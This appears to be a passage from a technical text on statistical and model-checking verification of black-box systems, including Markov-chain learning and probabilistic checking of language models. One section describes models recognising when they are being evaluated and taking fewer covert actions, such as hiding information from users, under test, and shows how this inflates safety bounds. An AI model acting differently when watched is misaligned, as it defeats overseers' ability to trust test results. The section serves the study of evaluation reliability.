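Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, estimate the size of a leak instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Their Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL) replaces "for every run" and "for some run" with operators for the minimum, the maximum and the average. For example, the vulnerability of a password system is

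MAX π₁ E π₂. success(π₁, π₂),

where π₁ supplies the attacker's guess, π₂ supplies a user's password, and success is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The average over π₂ is the probability that one guess succeeds, and the maximum over π₁ picks the best guess.

Hoeffding's inequality gives in advance the number of runs needed to estimate an average. If the values lie between a and b instead of 0 and 1, that number is multiplied by (b − a)². A maximum is harder to estimate, because the largest value in a sample may be well below the true one. Ahmadian and Torfah use extreme value theory to estimate the difference. They keep the values above a high threshold u, such as the top 5%, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ to the amounts by which these values exceed u. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at a finite point, and the estimated maximum is u − σ/ξ. The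 algorithm draws more runs until the estimated error is small enough, and no limit on the number of runs is known in advance.

When operators are nested, each outer run needs its own sample of inner runs, and the permitted error and risk must be divided among the levels. The table shows some results from the tool SVHyper at 95% confidence. The power example measures how much a chip's power consumption varies with its secret key. The mixnet example measures the smallest group of users among whom the sender of a message can hide.

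| Test | Tolerance | Estimate | True value | Samples | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, 10⁴ possibilities | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.185 | 17 million | 142 |
| Passwords, 10¹² possibilities | 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 37 million | 322 |
| Power, 4-bit register | 4 mV | 7.22 mV | 7 mV | 0.64 million | 2 |
| Power, 16-bit register | 4 mV | 21.23 mV | 22 mV | 341 million | 1,364 |
| Mixnet, buffer of 15 messages | 1.5 users | 3.97 users | 4 users | 21 million | 55 |

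All the estimates are within the tolerance. In the password example, the number of possible passwords grows by a factor of 100 million while the number of samples only doubles. The sample counts exactly match a calculation in which the tool tries 300 guesses in the smaller case and 600 in the larger one, each against 50,000 to 70,000 passwords. The method succeeds with so few guesses because popular passwords also come up often as guesses. If the tool drew its guesses evenly from 10¹² possibilities, 600 guesses would almost certainly miss the best one.

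A hidden master password that opens every account would defeat the estimate based on extreme value theory. The true vulnerability would be 1, but the estimate would stay near 0.05 unless the master password were among the 600 guesses. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the tail of the observed values, which contains no sign of an isolated exception. The theorem that guarantees an error within the tolerance therefore depends on an assumption about the tail and on approximations that are accurate only for large samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs neither.

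Ahmadian and Torfah report a related failure. In some systems with rare violations, the exact model checker MCHyper correctly rejected a requirement that SVHyper accepted. They point out that events less probable than the tolerance may go undetected.

QHL can also measure what an attacker learns from a display. The inner average then covers only runs that produced the same observation as a given run. With a black box, the tool has to generate runs and discard those that don't match. It would discard 97 of every 100 for signal b on the two-job device, and keep about one in a million with the random 20-bit number. If the simulator can save its state, the tool can start new runs from a point where the beginning already matches, but this helps only when the observation to be matched comes from the start of the run.

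Ahmadian and Torfah also list specialised leakage estimators, such as LeakWatch for Java programs. Some of these reduce the number of runs needed by combining sampling with exact analysis of parts of the program. Each estimates one fixed measure of leakage and may be more efficient than a general logic for a tester who needs only that measure.

### Trustworthiness as a frequency test

A tester can also compare a black box with a reference whose behaviour is known. The calculus TPTND (Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction), by D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, makes this comparison part of a logical proof. It uses the frequency criterion that Petrolo and colleagues adopt, with the expected probability a taken from a transparent model of how the system should behave. For an observed frequency f, the criterion is

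|f − a| ≤ tolerance.

ATCTL's degree of trustworthiness requires a Markov chain of the target, but this test needs only its outputs.

A fair die can serve as the transparent reference for a die of unknown make. The expected probability of a six is 1/6, or about 0.167. If 600 rolls give 125 sixes, the frequency is 0.208 and the difference is 0.042. The die passes if the difference is within the tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence gives a tolerance of 0.055 for 600 rolls, so the die passes. The normal approximation, which uses the known variance of a fair die, gives about 0.030, so the die fails. If 6,000 rolls produced the same frequency, the Hoeffding tolerance would be 0.018, and the die would fail by either method.

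The tolerance is wide when the sample is small, so a short test can pass a badly biased die. For 12 rolls the Hoeffding tolerance is 0.39, so any result from zero to six sixes passes. A die that lands on six half the time would pass with probability 0.61. Passing therefore means only that the test detected no problem, which is much weaker than evidence that the die is nearly fair.

For such evidence, the tester should first fix the largest acceptable difference, then require the observed difference plus the margin of error to stay within it. Suppose a difference of up to 0.05 is acceptable and 6,000 rolls give 1,080 sixes. The frequency is 0.18, which differs from 1/6 by about 0.013. With a margin of 0.018, the true difference is at most about 0.031, so the die passes this stricter test.

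The verdict applies to one output and one set of expectations. A die that shows 6 at the right rate but never shows 1 is trustworthy for 6 but not for 1. Frequencies also don't capture the order of outputs. A die that cycles through 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would pass for every face, even though anyone who watched it could predict the next roll.

Petrolo and colleagues' two senses of trust lead to different uses of the same result. Suppose 105 of 600 rolls are sixes, which passes even the tighter test. Two gamblers who accept the test both have basic trust in the die. The first knows that half the dice from this factory are loaded to show six with probability 0.2, while the second thinks that one in a thousand is. The result is about 0.35 times as likely from a loaded die as from a fair one, so the first gambler should still assign a probability of 0.26 to the die being loaded, and the second about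 0.0003. The first gambler can therefore reasonably accept the test but lack the more demanding kind of trust and refuse to bet.

### Whether the test resembles use

All these calculations assume that the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs that matter later. Younes states explicitly that stored runs must be representative of the system. Additional runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a difference between testing and use. If the hospital replaced its X-ray machines, a million X-rays from the old ones would give a very precise estimate of the old detection rate, but the rate could be different on the new machines.

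A system can also behave differently because it is being tested. A language model's input, for example, may show signs of a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. When the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how likely each was to be a test, it ranked a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real case about 83% of the time. The human comparison group did so 92% of the time.

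Test results can be misleading if a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more when the researchers reduced that awareness.

The effect on a statistical guarantee can be large. Suppose a system recognises a share q of its tests, never fails in those, and behaves in the others as it does in use. After n tests without a failure, only about n(1 − q) of them are informative, so the 95% bound on the failure probability rises from 3/n to

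3 / (n · (1 − q)).

For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.001 if the system recognises none of them, 0.01 if it recognises 90%, and 0.1 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. The tester usually doesn't know q, the fraction of tests recognised, and can't infer it from the results alone, because a safe system and one that recognises every test would both produce 3,000 successes.

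Stored runs from ordinary use avoid this problem, since nobody staged them as tests. They have the weaknesses Younes describes, and they record a failure only after it has happened to a real user. A developer can also copy real requests into tests, which makes the tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Either way, the sample covers only the kinds of request users have already made and the version of the system that answered them.

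## Learning a model of the black box and checking it

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of one formula at a time. A tester can instead build a Markov chain from the recorded runs and use an ordinary model checker to check many formulas on it, including "until" formulas without a deadline. ATCTL needs such a chain for every target, including full black boxes. However, Termine and colleagues define accuracy and trustworthiness without accounting for the error in an estimated chain.

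### From recorded runs to a verdict

Suppose a company rents a server that it can't inspect. The log shows each request in one of four conditions, which the company's tester treats as states: start, work, done and lost. Requests that reach done or lost stay there. To estimate the unknown transition probabilities, the tester records requests until there are 1,000 departures each from start and work, then divides the count of each transition by 1,000.

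| Transition | True probability | Count | Estimate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start to work | 0.8 | 804 | 0.804 | 0.754 to 0.854 |
| start to done | 0.2 | 196 | 0.196 | 0.146 to 0.246 |
| work to work | 0.3 | 296 | 0.296 | 0.246 to 0.346 |
| work to done | 0.699 | 704 | 0.704 | 0.654 to 0.754 |
| work to lost | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.0044 |

The first four pairs of bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, and the last pair comes from the tighter rule for events that never occurred. For all the bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the tester divides the 5% risk into four parts of 1.25%. Four parts are enough for the five pairs because the two probabilities from start sum to 1.

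The bounds define an imprecise Markov chain. Requests are most likely to get lost if the server moves from work to lost with probability 0.0044 and from work to done with probability only 0.654. The probability that a new request ever gets lost is then

0.854 × 0.0044 / (0.0044 + 0.654) ≈ 0.0057.

P≥0.99[F done] therefore holds in start with 95% confidence. P≥0.999[F done] remains undecided, although it is false because the true probability is 0.9989. A tester who used only the estimates would get a probability of 1 and wrongly accept the second formula.

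### An unseen transition and an ATCTL degree

The server makes 1,000 departures from work without losing a request with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so this mistake would be common.

Suppose the explaining model is a short set of rules under which the server eventually answers every request, and only the state *done* has the label "answered". The table gives the ATCTL degrees for this label in the state *start*.

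| Target's chain | Probability of reaching done | Target's set | Accuracy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 1 | {done} | 1 | 1 |
| True | 0.9989 | Empty | 0 | 0 |

One unseen transition with a probability of 0.001 changes both degrees from the worst possible value to the best. Using the formula P≥0.99[F answered] instead of the plain label reduces the error, because the start state then counts for both models. The true degrees are then 1/2, and the estimated ones are still 1.

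More data would help only if a lost request appeared, since no finite sample can prove a transition impossible. The tester therefore needs information that the runs can't supply. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews learning algorithms with guarantees for properties without a deadline. Some require the graph of possible transitions, and others use the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the tester knew that every possible transition had a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing a particular one in 1,000 departures would be at most about 0.00004. That assumption would be false for this server.

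A tester who knows which transitions are possible can use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number to each transition's count. Adding 1 to the three counts from work gives the transition to lost a probability of 1/1,003, which correctly makes both degrees 0. But if the server could never lose a request, smoothing would wrongly reduce both degrees from 1 to 0.

### Accuracy for a whole logic

Even when the learned chain has the right transitions, small errors in their probabilities can cause large errors in a verdict. Suppose a state moves to "good" or "bad" with probability 0.001 each and otherwise stays put. The probability of reaching "good" is 0.5. If the tester estimates the two probabilities as 0.0005 and 0.0015, the learned chain gives 0.25. The error has such a large effect because the system rarely leaves the state, and the result depends only on where it goes when it does.

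A general bound takes this into account. Suppose the two chains have the same possible transitions, and the errors in the probabilities out of any state add up to at most η. The probabilities of reaching a target state then differ by at most

ℓ · η / c.

The system can still reach the target from some of the other states. Each state in this group has a probability that the system, starting there, leaves the group within ℓ steps, and c is the smallest of these probabilities. In the example, ℓ = 1, η = 0.001 and c = 0.002, so the bound is 0.5, twice the actual error.

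A similar bound covers every "until" formula whose parts are CTL formulas. These parts depend only on which transitions are possible, so the model checker finds exactly the states that satisfy them. One set of recordings can therefore give a chosen accuracy for all such formulas at once, if the tester knows which transitions are possible and the runs visit every state often enough.

This guarantee does not extend to PCTL. If the true probability of ψ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4999, then P≥0.5[ψ] changes from true to false, and the probability of a larger formula that contains it can change from 1 to 0.

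For LTL, no learning method can guarantee a chosen accuracy for all formulas at once, because long formulas can magnify any error. Suppose the learned model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.501. One can write an enormously long LTL formula that is true exactly when heads make up more than 50.05% of the first four million tosses. This formula holds with probability about 0.02 for the real coin and 0.98 for the learned model.

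Rarely visited states take many steps to learn. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, show that the number of steps needed to learn a chain from one long run necessarily depends on how often the system visits its rarest state. It also depends on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If the system is in some state once in 10,000 steps, collecting the 738 visits that give an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million steps.

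*Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) gives sample sizes for using stored data to learn a system in which a controller chooses actions. Such data contain no information about the effect of an action in a state where the earlier controller never took it.

### When the states leave something out

All these bounds assume that the chosen states make the behaviour Markovian, so that the next step depends only on the current state. If this assumption is false, more data make the model's estimates more precise but do not correct the model.

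Suppose a new version of the two-job device shows "busy" for exactly three steps during the secret job and exactly two during the ordinary one, then "done". The tester can see which job is running and uses one state for each. From the counts, the tester estimates that the secret job continues with probability 2/3 and the ordinary job with probability 1/2. In the learned chain, either job can therefore last any number of steps. Both jobs can produce every display, so the secret is opaque and the disclosure D is 0. On the real device, three "busy" displays always reveal the secret job. Since this job runs with probability 0.3, D is 0.3.

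The tester could find the mistake by comparing what happens after different histories. The secret job always continues after its first "busy" display and never after its third, so the model needs separate states for these two moments.

Passive state-merging methods automate this comparison. They start with a tree that has one state for every observed beginning of a run, then merge states whose recorded futures agree within statistical error. Suppose signal *a* follows one history in 60 of 100 runs and another in 45 of 100, a difference of 0.15. A common test based on Hoeffding's inequality allows a difference of about 0.27 at the 5% level, so the method merges the two states. With 10,000 runs for each history and the same proportions, the test allows only about 0.027, so the states stay separate. A small dataset tends to produce a small model that leaves out real differences.

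In active learning, the algorithm chooses its experiments. Angluin's L\* algorithm learns a finite automaton through queries about whether the system accepts particular sequences and whether a proposed automaton is correct. A tester can answer the first kind of query by running the black box. The second kind is harder because running many sequences may reveal a disagreement between the automaton and the black box, but can't prove that none exists.

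*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) gives a partial solution for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. The method builds a second finite model alongside the learned one by grouping the network's internal states. Whenever the two models disagree about a sequence, it runs the network on that sequence and corrects whichever model is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either model matches the network, since both may make the same mistake. The method also requires access to the internal states, which a full black box doesn't provide.

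Learning and model checking can also alternate. In black-box checking, a method by Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, the model checker looks for a sequence that violates the property in the current automaton, and the tester runs it on the real system. If the system behaves the same way, the fault is certain. Otherwise, the sequence shows where the automaton needs correction. A finding of no fault is less certain because it depends on how accurately the learned automaton represents the system. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar approach.

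### Learning unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes

An aircraft's position and heading can take infinitely many values, so a tester can't count transitions between individual states. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) instead learn the unknown function f that gives the system's next state, f(x, a), from its current state x and one of finitely many actions a. They learn it from examples of states and actions with noisy measurements of the next state.

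Gaussian-process regression estimates f from these examples, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that is larger where data are scarce. For a given action and one coordinate of the state, the following bound holds for all x in the region at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β · σ(x), where β = B + R · √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R bounds the noise, and Γ bounds how much information the data can give about f. B bounds the norm of f, which is larger for functions that vary quickly. The norm depends on the kernel, the function that specifies how strongly the values at two points are related in the regression.

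The algorithm divides the state space into cells and computes where μ sends each cell. If all of a cell's image lies well inside another cell, the transition between them gets a lower bound close to 1. If the image lies well outside the other cell, the upper bound is close to 0. If it crosses the border, the bounds are 0 and 1. The result is a Markov decision process with interval probabilities. A PCTL model checker then sorts the cells into those that satisfy the formula, those that violate it and those that remain undecided.

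In the first case study, a linear system with two state variables must reach a goal without entering an obstacle, with probability at least 0.95. The last column of the table compares the transition intervals with those from the true equations.

| Data points | Time in seconds | Average width of intervals, relative to known system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 48 |
| 500 | 10.3 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 140 | 16 |

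Twenty times as much data makes the intervals only three times narrower. The method took 38 minutes on a nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells. The largest study models an aircraft that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. If the aircraft enters a restricted zone, it must also be able to reach a second area with probability at least 0.95. With 100,000 data points and 280 initial cells, the method classified 38.9% of the state space as satisfying or violating the requirement. After 35 hours of refinement, there were 309,092 cells and the method had classified 75.7% of the space, 49.3% as satisfying the requirement and 26.4% as violating it.

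These verdicts are less secure than Skovbekk and colleagues claim, because their formula for B is wrong in general. It divides the largest absolute value of f by the square root of the kernel's smallest value, so it ignores how fast f varies. With their kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, a function can stay between −1.1 and 1.1 but fall from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.1. Such a function has a norm of at least 20, but the formula gives about 1.4. The proof compares two matrices entry by entry, which doesn't establish the required inequality. The formula may still be safe for slowly varying dynamics, but an engineer would have to show this separately.

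Their formula for Γ also grows in proportion to the number of data points. With their kernel, the guaranteed error therefore can't fall below about 1.18 · R, however much data the tester collects. This minimum is only about 0.012 in the case studies, but it contradicts the remark that unlimited data could drive the error to zero. They mention that analyzing the kernel in more detail can improve the formula.

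Another difficulty is that the transition probabilities express confidence in the estimate of f. Since f is fixed, a given action in a given state always has the same result, but the model checker multiplies the probabilities along a run as if each step were an independent random event. If the confidence is 0.95 per cell, the product for two different cells is 0.9025, but without independence the probability that both estimates are right is only guaranteed to be at least 0.90. For 100 visits to the same cell, the product is about 0.006, but the confidence should still be 0.95 because every visit relies on the same estimate.

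### Learned policies and recurrent networks

A learned policy, such as a neural network that steers a robot, is easier to check if engineers already have a Markov decision process for its surroundings. A program can compute the network's action in every state the robot can reach. This gives a Markov chain with no estimation error, although the chain is only as accurate as the model of the surroundings.

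In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) cite earlier work by Gross and Spieker that extracts such chains from policies. They also describe MOSAIC, by Bacci and Parker (2020), which models a neural controller and its environment as a Markov decision process, sometimes with interval probabilities, and checks PCTL formulas with PRISM.

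For recurrent networks, the model's states have to come from the network itself. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) extracts probabilistic automata by combining probabilistic learning with clustering, which it uses to find a suitable level of detail. *DeepCruiser* (2018) groups a trained network's internal states and records how the training sequences move between the groups. It then builds a Markov decision process by computing separate transition probabilities for each input. This model covers more than the recorded sequences, but an input unlike the training data could cause a transition that the model lacks.

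### Language models as Markov chains

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) explains that the model would be a Markov chain over tokens if each token depended only on the one before it. In a large language model, each token can depend on all the text before it. Using the entire text so far as the state makes the chain exact but far too large. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

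*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMCHECKER, a tool that keeps only the most probable tokens at each step. It adds tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k, and sends the remaining probability to a terminal state. A separate function scores each text, for example by counting gendered words, so that PCTL formulas can refer to the score. Gross and colleagues applied the tool to models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

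For Gemma, the three most probable tokens have a total probability of 0.9 on average. If every step kept exactly three tokens with that total, there would be 59,049 ten-token texts, with a combined probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A result of zero for biased text would then not rule out biased text in the other 65% of cases.

Spieker and colleagues use the probability their method leaves out to bound its error. The method drops tokens with a probability below 0.5% and texts with a total probability below 0.0001, and stops after 20 tokens. If the remaining chain reaches a desired kind of complete text with probability p, and the total probability left out is q, the true probability is between p and p + q. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work for a service that returns only text.

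Spieker and colleagues' first case study is a small GPT-2 model with 53 tokens that plans the manufacture of machine parts. A plan should begin with one shaping operation, continue with any secondary operations and end with any finishing operations. They built 37,554 chains, one for each test part at each of eight levels of training. The table shows five of these levels. "Valid plan" is the average lower bound on the probability of a structurally valid plan, and the last column is the share of parts for which the probability of a correctly ordered plan is at least 0.9.

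| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy | Average states | Valid plan | Parts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 100% |

Three of these models have perfect test accuracy, but the method certifies very different shares of the parts. The plans discarded for the model trained on 15% of the data may also be correct, so this difference doesn't show that the model orders its plans badly. Small losses add up over a plan. Dropping 0.6% at each of 16 steps leaves about 91%. For the model trained on 70% of the data, lowering the token threshold fiftyfold raised the probability of a valid plan only from 0.975 to 0.981.

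The method can also find the most probable violation. For the model trained on 1% of the data, it found a plan that began with a finishing operation and had a probability of 0.0035. This is a definite fault in the original model, because every path in the chain is also a path in that model, with the same probability. But if the method finds no violation, the discarded texts may still contain one.

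The second case study is a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text. For 200 short prompts, the chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to build and 43 seconds to check. An external program tested whether each complete formula described a chemically valid molecule. For the 90 prompts with at least one valid result, the average probability was 0.248 for a complete formula and 0.084 for a valid one, so invalid formulas made up about two thirds of the probability of completion.

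Spieker and colleagues also report that the other 110 prompts never produced a valid molecule, but this is true only of the texts they kept. Even for the 90 successful prompts, the method cut off about 75% of the probability, so the true average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 0.084 to about 0.84, a range too wide to tell us much about the model as a whole.

Another approach keeps the number of states small by grouping the language model's internal states, as in recurrent networks. *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) reports that an earlier tool, LUNA, needed hundreds to millions of groups. ReGA uses only the internal directions that best separate safe from harmful text, reduces them to between 8 and 64 dimensions, and estimates a Markov chain over the resulting groups. Its safety scores rank a harmful prompt above a safe one about 97.5% of the time. This supports using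 ReGA as an alarm, but a PCTL verdict would depend on how well the chain predicts what the language model will do next, which this result doesn't measure.

A chain can also keep a limited memory of earlier tokens. *Additive Multi-Step Markov Chains and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Usatenko, Melnyk and Pritula, 2026) explores chains in which each of the last N tokens contributes separately to the probability of the next. With two possible tokens and N = 20, an unrestricted chain must distinguish 1,048,576 histories, while an additive one needs only about 20 contributions. But an additive chain can't represent every rule, such as one that makes the next token 1 exactly when the last two differ. It would get this rule wrong however much text the tester collected.
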